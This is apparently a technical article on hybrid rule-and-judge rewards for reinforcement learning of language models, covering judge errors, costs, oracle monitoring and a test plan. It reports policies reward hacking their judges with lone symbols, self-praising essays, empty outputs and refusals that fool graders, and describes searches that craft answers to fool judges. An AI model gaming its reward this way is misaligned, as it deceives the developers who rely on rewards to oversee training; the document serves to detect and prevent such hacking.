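Using several judges helps less than their number suggests, because they can share the same errors. Yue and Vance found that a panel preserved doubts its members shared, and the trained policy then refused to answer the questions involved. Gupta and Joshi cite a related result in which nine leading judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones.

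### Limiting how far the policy moves

The experiment on grade-school mathematics also tested two restraints on the policy: the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, and gradient regularisation, which discourages the policy from moving to places where the reward changes steeply. The researchers tried gradient regularisation because they had seen gradients grow when hacking began. Both restraints prevented excessive hacking, but gradient regularisation produced the more accurate policy. Training with a weak judge and gradient regularisation also matched the results of training with a stronger judge without gradient regularisation.

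These restraints do not distinguish wrongly accepted answers from correct ones, so they can slow useful learning too. Huang and colleagues set the drift penalty to zero in all their runs. A small penalty might have delayed the collapse with the fine-tuned judge, but they did not test this.

### Correcting training with audits

Moya and colleagues prove that a judge's wrong acceptances cannot be identified from its verdicts alone. If the judge gave the same verdicts in two worlds, one where every accepted answer is correct and one where some are not, the policy would write the same answers and receive the same rewards and updates in both. No monitor that relies only on this record could distinguish the two worlds, and no adjustment based on it could be guaranteed to reduce false positives without also reducing correct answers.

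The proof assumes that the monitor has no other information about correctness. A person has such information when they see a punctuation mark accepted as the answer to a sum, and the filter described above uses it too. A more trusted grader provides similar information about less obvious mistakes.

Moya and colleagues correct training directly by auditing a sample of accepted answers to find out which are correct. They use these labels to calculate an extra update, added to the ordinary one, that makes the audited errors less likely and correct answers more likely. The correction works only if it is strong enough to outweigh the judge's reward for errors. It reversed the trend in a language model whose reward had been rising while its correctness fell. The theory assumes that the judge never rejects a correct answer, which is untrue of the judges discussed here, and nobody has yet tested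 the method on a hybrid reward.

Egashira and colleagues tried the simpler approach of replacing the flawed grader with an exact one on some steps. Using the exact grader every tenth step was enough to prevent most of the harm in runs that would otherwise have plateaued, but runs heading for collapse needed it every second step. In most cases the policy kept producing the rewarded feature but learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. An output consisting of a lone symbol cannot also be correct, so exact grading might discourage that exploit more directly.

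## What does the judge add to the cost and complexity of the training environment?

A model that checks answers can add as little as 6% to training time or make training three times as long. The increase depends largely on how much text the model writes before its verdict and whether it can work while the policy is still writing answers. The judge also adds a prompt, a model version and a server to the training environment, and a change or fault in any of them can change the reward.

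### Counting the calls

Huang and colleagues graded 8,192 answers per step, eight for each of 1,024 questions. If a share $p$ of the answers are correct, and the rule has a recall of $s$ and almost no false positives, a fallback judge receives

$$\text{judge calls per step} = 8192\,(1 - p\,s)$$

Suppose 43% of the answers are correct and the rule's recall is 0.93, Math-Verify's average over the four mathematics datasets. The rule then accepts 40% of the answers and passes the rest, about 4,900 per step, to the judge. A run of 500 steps needs about 2.5 million judge calls.

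The judge receives the most answers early in training and on hard questions, because the policy is wrong more often and the rule rejects more of its answers. If the rule's recall stays the same, the judge receives about 7,400 answers per step when the policy is right 10% of the time and 2,100 when it is right 80% of the time.

Improving the rule barely reduces this load, because only about 250 of the 4,900 rejected answers are correct. Even a rule with perfect recall would send the rest to the judge. Reusing verdicts could reduce it more, since a policy often gives the same wrong answer to a question several times. If the judge runs at temperature zero and receives only final answers, the program can store the judge's first verdict on an answer and apply it to the repeats.

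### Why some judges slow training more than others

The small R1-Distill judge added 25.7% to Huang and colleagues' training time, or roughly 15 to 19 hours for a three-day run on 32 GPUs. TinyV, the trained verifier from Xu and colleagues, is the same size but added only 6%.

TinyV outputs a single word, while the R1-Distill judge reasons at length. Each token requires another pass through the model, so a 400-token explanation takes about 400 passes, while a one-word verdict takes only one or two. Training took 53.7 hours with the version of TinyV that reasons first, compared with 18.7 hours with the one-word version.

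The percentages also depend on how long the rest of the training step takes. Huang and colleagues let the policy write up to 8,192 tokens per answer, at least twice the limit in Xu and colleagues' runs, so grading probably took a smaller share of each step's time. This may help explain why a reasoning judge increased Huang and colleagues' training time by only about a quarter, although the two teams also used different hardware.

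Running the judge while the policy is still generating answers can reduce the delay from judging. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) measured this in a system that grades 512 open-ended responses per step. Its judges score each response overall and against a list of criteria, which is more work than comparing two final answers.

| Reward | Generation and grading | Rest of the step | Total | Added time |
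|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 154 s | 159 s | 313 s | |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, after generation | 403 s | 160 s | 563 s | 79.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, during generation | 291 s | 158 s | 449 s | 43.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, during generation | 179 s | 158 s | 337 s | 7.7% |

With the slower judge, grading took 247 seconds and generation took 156, so running them fully in parallel would still have taken at least 247 seconds. Switching to a faster judge removed most of the remaining delay.

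The 7.7% measures only time. The judges also needed 16 GPUs of their own, as many as the policy used. If no other run had used the judges, the GPU time per step would have more than doubled, from about 5,000 to 10,800 GPU-seconds. Several runs shared them, so the true increase may have been smaller.

### Where the judge runs

Huang and colleagues ran the judge on the same GPUs as the policy and moved it out of GPU memory when it was idle. This needs no extra hardware, but the two models have to share memory. At two bytes per parameter, a 1.5-billion-parameter judge takes up 3 GB and a 72-billion-parameter one 144 GB, which is more than an 80 GB GPU can hold.

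Sharing GPUs can also delay the judge's grading. According to the *Reward Loop* page in the documentation for verl, the framework Huang and colleagues used, verl grades answers as they arrive only if the reward is rule-based or the reward model has its own GPUs. *RollPacker* (2025) describes a way to avoid this delay by running the judge and the model being trained on the same GPU at once, keeping most of the judge's layers in ordinary memory and copying them to the GPU as needed.

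Dedicated GPUs let the judge start as soon as the first answer is ready, but they sit idle much of the time. In *RollArt*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reserved four of 32 GPUs for a 7-billion-parameter judge, which used only 7.4% of their capacity on average. *RollPacker* reports about 22.6% for a judge of the same size.

In another experiment, Gao and colleagues moved the judge to a serverless platform, which supplies GPUs only when requests arrive. This freed four GPUs, doubling the number available for generating answers, and cut the time for that stage from 158 to 77 seconds. Sending an answer to the remote judge added 0.01 seconds on average and 2.1 seconds at most. The developer still pays for the remote GPUs, but only while they are in use.

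Freezing the judge makes it easier to run multiple copies. Since its weights never change, any copy can grade any answer. If the developer updated the judge during training, every copy would need the new weights.

With a commercial service, the developer doesn't have to run the judge, but the service may limit the number of requests. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) describes a system that called DeepSeek-R1 through a service with a limit of 200 requests per minute. This caused little delay because the system called the judge only on uncertain cases, 92 to 276 times per batch. At the same limit, a training step with 4,900 calls would spend about 25 minutes on them, and 500 such steps would take more than eight days. Many services now allow far more requests, but a developer should check the limit before choosing one.

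Remote services also fail. VeRL-Omni's *Using an External HTTP Scorer Service* describes a setup for image-generation rewards that allows 120 seconds per attempt and, by default, up to three attempts. A single request that never gets a reply could therefore hold up a training step for six minutes.

### What the reward now depends on

Small differences in the judge's prompt can change what the policy learns. Huang and colleagues ask the judge whether two answers are "mathematically equivalent", while Xu and colleagues tell TinyV to look for answers that are "essentially correct" but rejected over minor discrepancies. A judge following the first instruction should reject 85.71 for 600/7, but one following the second might accept it and teach the policy that rounding is fine. Because editing the prompt changes the reward, the developer should record each edit as a reward change.

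The judge's prompt also has to suit the program that extracts the answer. NVIDIA's documentation for its NeMo-Skills tools warns that symbolic comparison can be very inaccurate on multiple-choice questions, because an answer may be a letter or the expression it stands for. A judge can match "B" with "12" only if its prompt includes the options, so its verdict is a guess if the extraction program passes on just the two answers.

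Randomness in the judge's output can reverse the training signal. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* tested this by scoring the same 16 responses to each of 100 prompts ten times. With model judges alone, a response's advantage changed sign between repeats 18.6% of the time, so whether training would make that response more or less likely depended on chance. Adding code to check requirements such as length and keywords reduced the figure to 11.8%. Yes-or-no comparisons with a reference answer are probably more stable than these graded scores, especially at temperature zero.

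The developer also has to decide what happens when the judge times out or returns output the program cannot read. NeMo Gym, NVIDIA's software for building training environments, gives a failed judge call a reward of 0 and records it in a separate file. NVIDIA tells developers to apply this handling only to the judge call, because otherwise the program would also record ordinary bugs as judge failures.

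If the judge fails for a whole step and its scores default to zero, every correct answer gets zero unless the judge is only a fallback, in which case the rule's verdicts stand. Even with a fallback judge, timeouts may not be random, because a reasoning judge probably runs out of time most often on long, complicated expressions, where it is most needed.

Rule-based checks need time limits too, particularly for code. *RollPacker* reports that about 5% of prompts in one coding run reached a 30-second limit on tests. The system now sets the limit at 1.5 times the longest time a correct answer has needed, with a minimum of 2 seconds and a maximum of 30.

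### How a change of judge alters the reward

A service may offer a model under a general name and later switch that name to a newer version. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* avoided this by using a dated version of GPT-5 to write its grading criteria. A developer who hosts the judge can also change it accidentally by loading the wrong model after a restart.

Suppose training restarts with the general 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge instead of the 7-billion-parameter one. The table shows the effect on a step with 8,192 answers, using the same rule and policy as before and the judges' average error rates in Huang and colleagues' tests.

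| | 7B judge | 1.5B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers the judge recovers | 126 | 133 |
| Wrong answers the judge accepts | 93 | 266 |
| Average reward | 0.427 | 0.449 |

The average reward rises by 2.2 points even though the policy has not changed, and the judge now rewards almost three times as many wrong answers. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one answer in a group of eight wrong answers rises from about 15% to 37%.

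Switching to a stricter judge would lower rewards, which could look like a decline in the policy. Recording the judge's exact model and prompt with each reward would let the developer trace such a change to its cause.

### What it costs to do without the judge

A developer can instead write more rules. Huang and colleagues note that this takes time and expertise in the subject, and that rules still often fail when the answer depends on context, such as whether "3 hours" matches "180 minutes". Xu and colleagues sorted the mismatches they found into 31 subtypes. One subtype involves the decimal comma. "3,14" can mean 3.14 in one dataset and a list of two numbers in another, so a rule that helps with the first can cause errors in the second.

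The judge costs money in every training run, whereas a rule costs almost nothing to run once written. Huang and colleagues' judge used roughly 470 to 590 GPU-hours per run, or about $1,400 to $1,800 at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour. That is perhaps a few days of a programmer's pay, so the judge is probably cheaper than writing rules for a single run on a new subject. Good rules are likely to be the better investment over dozens of runs on the same kind of question.

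Discarding the questions on which the rule rejects correct answers takes little compute but can remove a lot of data. In Xu and colleagues' audit of Big-Math, the rule rejected at least one correct answer to about 40,000 questions. When they trained on 5,000 hard questions from the collection, about half had produced at least one false negative by the end of training.

The benefit from each judge call depends heavily on the kind of question. The next table again assumes that 43% of answers are correct and that the judge recovers 51% of the correct answers that the rule rejects, as the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge did in mathematics. The recall for whole numbers is also assumed.

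| Kind of answer | Rule's recall | Judge calls per step | Correct answers recovered | Calls per recovered answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers | 0.99 | 4,700 | 18 | 260 |
| Mixed mathematics | 0.93 | 4,900 | 126 | 39 |
| General science | 0.47 | 6,500 | 950 | 7 |

Given the judge's cost, rules are the better choice for whole numbers, multiple-choice questions where the policy must give a letter, and programs with thorough tests. The judge is the better choice for general science, short phrases taken from documents, and collections that mix many answer formats. For mixed mathematics, which falls in between, it makes sense to fix the rule's formatting errors first, and then see whether recovering the correct answers it still rejects justifies thousands of judge calls per step.

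## How should a hybrid reward be tested before and during training?

Before training, a developer should measure the judge's errors on answers that the rule-based check has rejected, then search for wrong answers that the judge accepts. During training, a more trusted grader should regrade a sample of the policy's answers at regular intervals, because the policy may produce answers that trigger grading errors the earlier tests missed.

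### Which answers to test the judge on

A fallback judge grades only the answers that the rule has rejected, so its accuracy on all answers is misleading. In the earlier example with 1,000 answers, 600 are correct, and the rule accepts 528 of these and no wrong ones. A judge that always repeated the rule's verdict would be right on 92.8% of all answers, but as a fallback it would recover none of the 72 correct answers that the rule rejected.

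Real judges also do much worse on the answers that the rule-based check rejects. In tests by Huang and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge had 99.7% precision and 95.4% recall on all MATH answers, but 92% precision and 43% recall on those that Math-Verify had rejected. On Skywork-OR1, the 1.5-billion-parameter version had 95% precision and 88% recall on all answers, but 57% and 45% on the rejected ones.

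The test answers should come from the policy the developer plans to train, because other models make different mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of a verifier that worked without reference answers. The share of wrong answers it rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the answers got stronger. It also rejected 49% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% in the easiest. A judge with a reference answer should be less prone to these errors, but researchers have barely measured whether it is.

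Because the policy keeps changing, the developer should repeat the measurement during training. Plesner and colleagues could do this easily for judges that predicted the results of unit tests, since running the tests showed which predictions were right. In mathematics, a stronger model or a person has to supply the labels.

### How many answers to label

Suppose the judge accepts none of 300 wrong answers. If its true false positive rate were 1%, the chance of such a clean result would be

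$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$$

If a judge accepts none of the $n$ wrong answers in a test, its true rate of accepting wrong answers could still be as high as about $3/n$, at the 95% confidence level. For 300 wrong answers, that limit is about 1%. In a training step with 5,000 judge calls, nearly all of them on wrong answers, a 1% rate would produce about 50 false rewards.

| Wrong answers tested, none accepted | Highest plausible false positive rate | False rewards per 5,000 calls |
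|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 150 |
| 300 | 1% | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 15 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5 |

Measuring recall takes more labelling, because few of the rejected answers are correct. With the rule and policy from the section on costs, about 250 of 4,900 rejected answers are correct, so a developer would have to label nearly 2,000 to find 100 correct ones. If the judge accepted half of those 100, its recall could still plausibly be from 40% to 60%.

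Testing one answer to each of 300 questions is also better than testing eight answers to each of 38. Xin found a correlation of 0.53 between a rule's errors within a group of eight answers. If a judge's errors clustered as strongly, 300 answers in groups of eight would provide less information by a factor of $1 + 7 \times 0.53$, or about 4.7, which is only as much information as 64 independent answers. The highest plausible false positive rate would then be nearly 5%.

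Even a large random sample can miss a rare exploit. Lyu and colleagues found hacking patterns in about one in 9,200 outputs from an untrained policy. At that rate, a sample of 3,000 outputs would contain none about 72% of the time.

### What judge benchmarks show

Public benchmarks are an easy way to start comparing judges. For *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) collected questions with reference answers from 41 sources and had 22 language models answer them. The final set has 1,000 questions, each with one right and one wrong answer, and at least two people checked every label. The questions are split evenly among four answer types, which are numbers, mathematical expressions, multiple choice and free text.

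A second set, VerifyBench-Hard, has 1,000 answers on which five strong judges split three to two. In one case, a model asked to alphabetize 19 words left out "cortex" and "foot". The table shows the accuracy of some of the graders on both sets, with a grader that rejects everything for comparison.

| Grader | Kind | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject everything | | 50.0% | 70.9% |
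| Math-Verify | Rule | 67.0% | 76.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | General-purpose | 61.0% | 33.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | General-purpose | 81.1% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | General-purpose | 92.0% | 72.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | General-purpose | 92.4% | 62.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | General-purpose | 94.8% | 84.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | General-purpose | 95.9% | 87.9% |
| xVerify-3B-Ia | Trained verifier | 90.4% | 82.7% |
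| CompassVerifier-32B | Trained verifier | 92.6% | 87.9% |

On the hard set, several judges that do well on the ordinary set barely beat a grader that rejects every answer. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct does worse than that grader, but its score is low partly because it was one of the five judges whose disagreements Yan and colleagues used to choose the answers. Only two or three of the five could be right on any answer, so their average score could hardly exceed 60%.

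Results for each type of answer are more useful than the average. GPT-4o graded 97% of whole-number answers correctly but only 78% of equations. Judges often rejected answers that listed several values in a different order from the reference or left an expression unsimplified. A rule is also likely to reject such answers, so they make up a large share of what a fallback judge grades.

The benchmark also shows how much judges rely on the reference answer. Without it, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 95.8% to 78.9%. A developer should therefore test the judge with the exact prompt that the training run will use, since a model that scores well with a reference answer may do much worse without one.

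### How well accuracy predicts training

Yan and colleagues used four of these general-purpose models as judges to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics with GRPO. Gupta and Joshi summarise the result as a rough threshold in judge accuracy on VerifyBench. The two judges that scored 81% or less (Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B) left the policy worse than before training, while the two that scored 92% or more (Qwen3-4B and gpt-oss-20b) improved it.

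These results don't show where the threshold lies, because no judge in the experiment scored between 81% and 92%. The threshold also doesn't apply to rule-based checks. Math-Verify scores 67% on VerifyBench, yet Huang and colleagues raised their policy's average score by 14 points with Math-Verify as the only reward. Half of VerifyBench is multiple choice or free text, where Math-Verify does little better than rejecting every answer, whereas the policy's training questions were about mathematics.

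The failure of Qwen3-1.7B is more informative. On a test set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, accuracy is the average of recall and the share of wrong answers rejected, so Youden's index is

$$J = 2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1$$

For Qwen3-1.7B, this gives 0.62. If the judge's errors had been random, the policy should still have improved, but more slowly than with an exact reward. The policy got worse, so the judge probably made systematic errors, or more errors on the policy's answers than on the benchmark.

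Higher accuracy can also bring little benefit in training. In *xVerify*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a family of verifiers and tested them on answers to seven benchmarks held out of the training data. Their 7-billion-parameter verifier was right 96.4% of the time, compared with 55.5% for Math-Verify. But Gupta and Joshi reported that xVerify improved on Math-Verify by only 0.8 points when used as a training reward.

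Part of the explanation may be that most of the 41-point difference in accuracy came from tasks that Math-Verify was not built for. The difference on mathematics alone was about seven points (94.9% against 87.7%). The policy can also adapt to a strict rule. Gupta and Joshi note that policies learned to put answers in the box that Math-Verify looks for, which leaves fewer false negatives for a verifier to correct.

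Fine-tuning a model on the solutions a judge accepts tests the judge's effect on training with less compute. Yan and colleagues had a model write 64 solutions to each question and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on only those the judge accepted. The solutions selected by gpt-oss-20b led to a better model than those selected by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a less accurate judge. This method takes one round of grading, but it cannot reveal reward hacking, because the model writing the solutions is not trained on the judge's verdicts.

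### Trying to fool the judge

A developer should next give the judge answers that are known to be wrong and see which ones it accepts. The patterns described earlier, such as lone symbols and false claims of correctness, make a good basic set. The developer should measure the acceptance rate separately for each pattern.

Automated search can find weaknesses that nobody thought to test for. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) adapts fuzzing, a standard way of testing software with large numbers of generated inputs, to reward programs. The method starts with a task and its correct answer, generates right and wrong variations of that answer, and runs a lenient grader and a strict grader on each. Answers that only the lenient grader accepts point to possible exploits.

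Ray first tested deliberately faulty checkers. For a mathematics checker, random search through a fixed pool of answers found an exploit within two attempts in 94 of 100 trials, and within four in all 100. Another search, which kept successful exploits and varied them, raised the share of test cases that exposed a fault from 51% to 100% after one round.

The answer checker Math-Verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. In all ten, the response contained the right number but did not mark it as the final answer. Whether this counts as an error depends on whether the task requires a marked answer. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60, but it could read only 76% of all responses, compared with 90% for Math-Verify.

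A grader can therefore have a low false positive rate because it failed to parse the answers, not because it identified them as wrong. In Ray's test of a checker for structured data, the program accepted none of 80 wrong inputs because it could not parse any. A judge that runs out of space before giving a verdict can produce the same result, so a developer should count unreadable verdicts separately from rejections.

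Ray tested only software and did not train a language model, but the search can be adapted to a judge. No second grader is needed if a program generates answers that are made to be wrong, for example by changing a sign, removing one element from a set or substituting the answer to another question. The program can then vary whichever answers the judge accepts.

Gupta and Joshi describe a search designed for judges, which looks for exploits among words the judge is likely to produce. The search raised the false positive rate above 90% in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. These rates are an upper limit. More realistic additions to an answer fooled judges based on Llama models 27.5% to 58% of the time, and those based on Qwen or Gemma models at most 23% of the time.

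A judge can fail these tests and still train a good policy, as the frozen judge in Huang and colleagues' experiment did. The policy may never produce the exploit, or the exploit may earn too little reward for the policy to learn it. Gupta and Joshi cite a planted weakness that the policy never learned to exploit because doing so earned reward only half the time. A developer who finds a weakness should fix it if a simple filter is enough, and otherwise monitor it during training.

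Passing these tests does not guarantee that a policy won't find a way to exploit the reward. Gupta and Joshi also mention a process reward model that resisted deliberate attacks but that a policy still learned to exploit. It therefore also helps to grade a large sample of the policy's own answers and list the texts that the judge accepts for many different questions. Some of these may be legitimate, since a number such as 12 can be the right answer to several questions, but a lone bracket on the list means the judge is accepting wrong answers.

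### Monitoring with an oracle reward

An oracle reward is a more trusted grade that the developer uses to check the training reward, but never to train the policy. At each checkpoint, Huang and colleagues sampled 1,000 training questions, had the policy answer them, and graded the answers with GPT-4o as the oracle. They compared the average oracle reward with the average training reward.

They checked GPT-4o against two people on 1,000 answers and measured the agreement with Cohen's kappa:

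$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of answers on which two graders agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa was 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement. If both graders mark 80% of answers as correct, a kappa of 0.93 means they agree on about 98% of answers.

That figure covers all answers, so it has the same weakness as a judge's overall accuracy. If the rule rejected a quarter of the answers, and all the disagreements between GPT-4o and people were among those, they would disagree on about 9% of the answers the judge has to grade. A developer should also check the oracle on rejected answers, and could now choose a stronger model than GPT-4o.

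The check is cheap enough to run often. Chen and colleagues paid $13 to $20 to grade about 6,000 answers with GPT-4o, or about $2 to $3 per 1,000. Frequent checks matter because a policy can change quickly. In the collapses that Gupta and Joshi describe, policies had mostly settled on empty outputs within about 170 steps, so a check every 200 steps could miss the whole change. Checking every 25 steps would leave time to intervene.

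### How to read the gap

If the oracle is right, and a share $p$ of the policy's answers are correct, the gap between the two averages is

$$\text{training reward} - \text{oracle reward} = (1-p)\,\rho^+ - p\,\rho^-$$

where $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$ are the hybrid reward's false positive and false negative rates. The two kinds of error pull the gap in opposite directions, so a gap of zero doesn't mean that the reward is accurate.

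In the earlier example, the policy is right 60% of the time, and the hybrid reward rejects 6% of correct answers and accepts 3.9% of wrong ones. The training reward is then about 2 points below the oracle's. If the false positive rate rises to 9%, the gap closes to zero. The two rewards would appear to agree better on a graph, although the judge now accepts more than twice as many wrong answers. Counting false positives separately from false negatives would show this increase.

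The gap between the training reward and the oracle also varies by chance. If the two disagree on 6% of 1,000 answers, the gap's 95% margin of error is about 1.5 points, and changes within that margin mean little. But in Huang and colleagues' general science run with the fine-tuned judge, the gap reached about 20 points, meaning the judge rewarded roughly 200 more answers per 1,000 than GPT-4o did.

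When the gap between the training reward and the oracle reward widens, the developer should read the answers on which the graders disagree. Many similar or meaningless answers suggest reward hacking. Correct answers in an unusual form may mean that the oracle is too strict. If the gap jumps suddenly on every kind of question, the cause is more likely to be a change in the judge's version or prompt. If the oracle reward stays level while the training reward rises, the policy has stopped improving, and if the oracle reward falls, training is making the policy worse.

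It helps to set a stopping rule before training. One reasonable rule is to pause if the gap rises more than 3 points above its starting value at two checkpoints in a row. The developer can then fix the judge and resume from the last good checkpoint, because the policy at a later one may already have learned the exploit.

### When the oracle is wrong too

A policy can learn answers that fool both graders, which keeps the gap small. For example, the refusals in Liu and colleagues' experiments fooled a larger model and GPT-4.1 as well as the training judge. Gupta and Joshi list protecting the oracle as an open problem. An oracle that compares answers with the reference will also be wrong wherever the reference is wrong.

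As a safeguard, people can read a few dozen answers at each checkpoint, especially those that the rule rejected and both models accepted. A person would immediately notice a lone bracket or an essay that praises itself. An AI system can do some of this reading. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, an auditing agent with no information about the judge flagged all six hacked runs.

The developer can also track the policy's accuracy on held-out questions with whole-number answers, using only the rule to grade them, so the policy cannot raise this score by fooling the judge. If the training reward rises while this accuracy falls, something is wrong even if the oracle agrees with the judge.

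### Comparing the trained models

The final evaluation should use a different grader from the one used in training. For mathematics, a rule is suitable for grading simple answers, while a model from another family, checked by people, is suitable for the rest. Gupta and Joshi point out that the same training method has received different scores in papers that used different graders, so a report should name the grader.

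The rule, the judge and their combination each need several training runs. In Plesner and colleagues' experiments, scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1.0 to 1.5 points. At 1.5 points, three runs per reward would leave a margin of error of about 3.4 points on the difference between two rewards, more than the 2.3-point gain that Huang and colleagues found. An 80% chance of detecting a gain of that size would require seven or eight runs per reward. Using a smaller policy reduces the compute needed.

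Testers should evaluate both the best and the final checkpoint, because a model's score can fall during training. Plesner and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with exact rewards, and its score peaked at 0.658 but ended at 0.505. The measured effect of wrong rewards can also depend on how many attempts the model gets. When they inverted the rewards for 40% of groups, the share of problems that their Qwen3 8B policy solved on the first attempt fell from 81% to 76%, but the share it solved at least once in 16 attempts did not change.

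Results from one model family may not apply to another. Gupta and Joshi found that of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. In one of these studies, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the reward was flipped for 40% of questions, close to the 75.9% it reached with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped.

Results from Qwen models also raise doubts about the benchmarks. Gupta and Joshi report that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. One possible reason is that the model had already seen the questions. Given the first 60% of each problem's text, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, while Llama-3.1-8B could do so for 3.8%. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but the gains from random rewards largely disappeared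 on the newer AIME 2025.

*Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) avoids the problem by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH instead of a Qwen model. The model's score rose from 38% to between 53% and 56%, which leaves enough room to compare methods. A developer who prefers a Qwen model should also train one policy with random rewards and use benchmarks published after the model's training cutoff. If random rewards produce most of the improvement, the benchmark is a poor test of the judge.

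### A test plan

Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol because studies rarely describe their graders in enough detail for others to reproduce the graders' errors. The plan below builds on that protocol and starts with the cheapest tests, so that a developer can reject a bad judge before paying for a long training run.

1. Record the judge's exact version and prompt, its output limit, the program that extracts answers, and how the system handles unreadable verdicts. Have people check a sample of the reference answers.
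2. Sample one answer to each of several thousand training questions from the untrained policy, and run the rule. Label the rejected answers with a strong model, and have people regrade a few hundred of them.
3. Calculate the judge's false positive and false negative rates on those rejected answers, with margins of error and separate results for each type of answer. Drop the judge if its false positives would cancel out the benefit of the correct answers it recovers.
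4. Test content-free answers and run an automated search for others that the judge wrongly accepts. After fixing a weakness, search again from scratch, because the old exploits show only that the fix works on them.
5. Train a small policy with the rule alone and with the hybrid reward, and practise the oracle checks. Continue for at least as many steps as the full run if possible, since hacking in Huang and colleagues' experiments took 200 to 450 steps to appear.
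6. Start the full run with a stopping rule already in place. Compare the training and oracle rewards every 25 steps or so, read some of the answers, and measure the judge's error rates again at the end.
7. Compare policies trained with the rule, the judge, both and random rewards. Use several runs, a second model family, recent benchmarks and a separate grader, and report the final checkpoint as well as the best one.
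8. Publish the judge's verdicts along with the code, so that others can regrade the same answers and find errors that the oracle missed.
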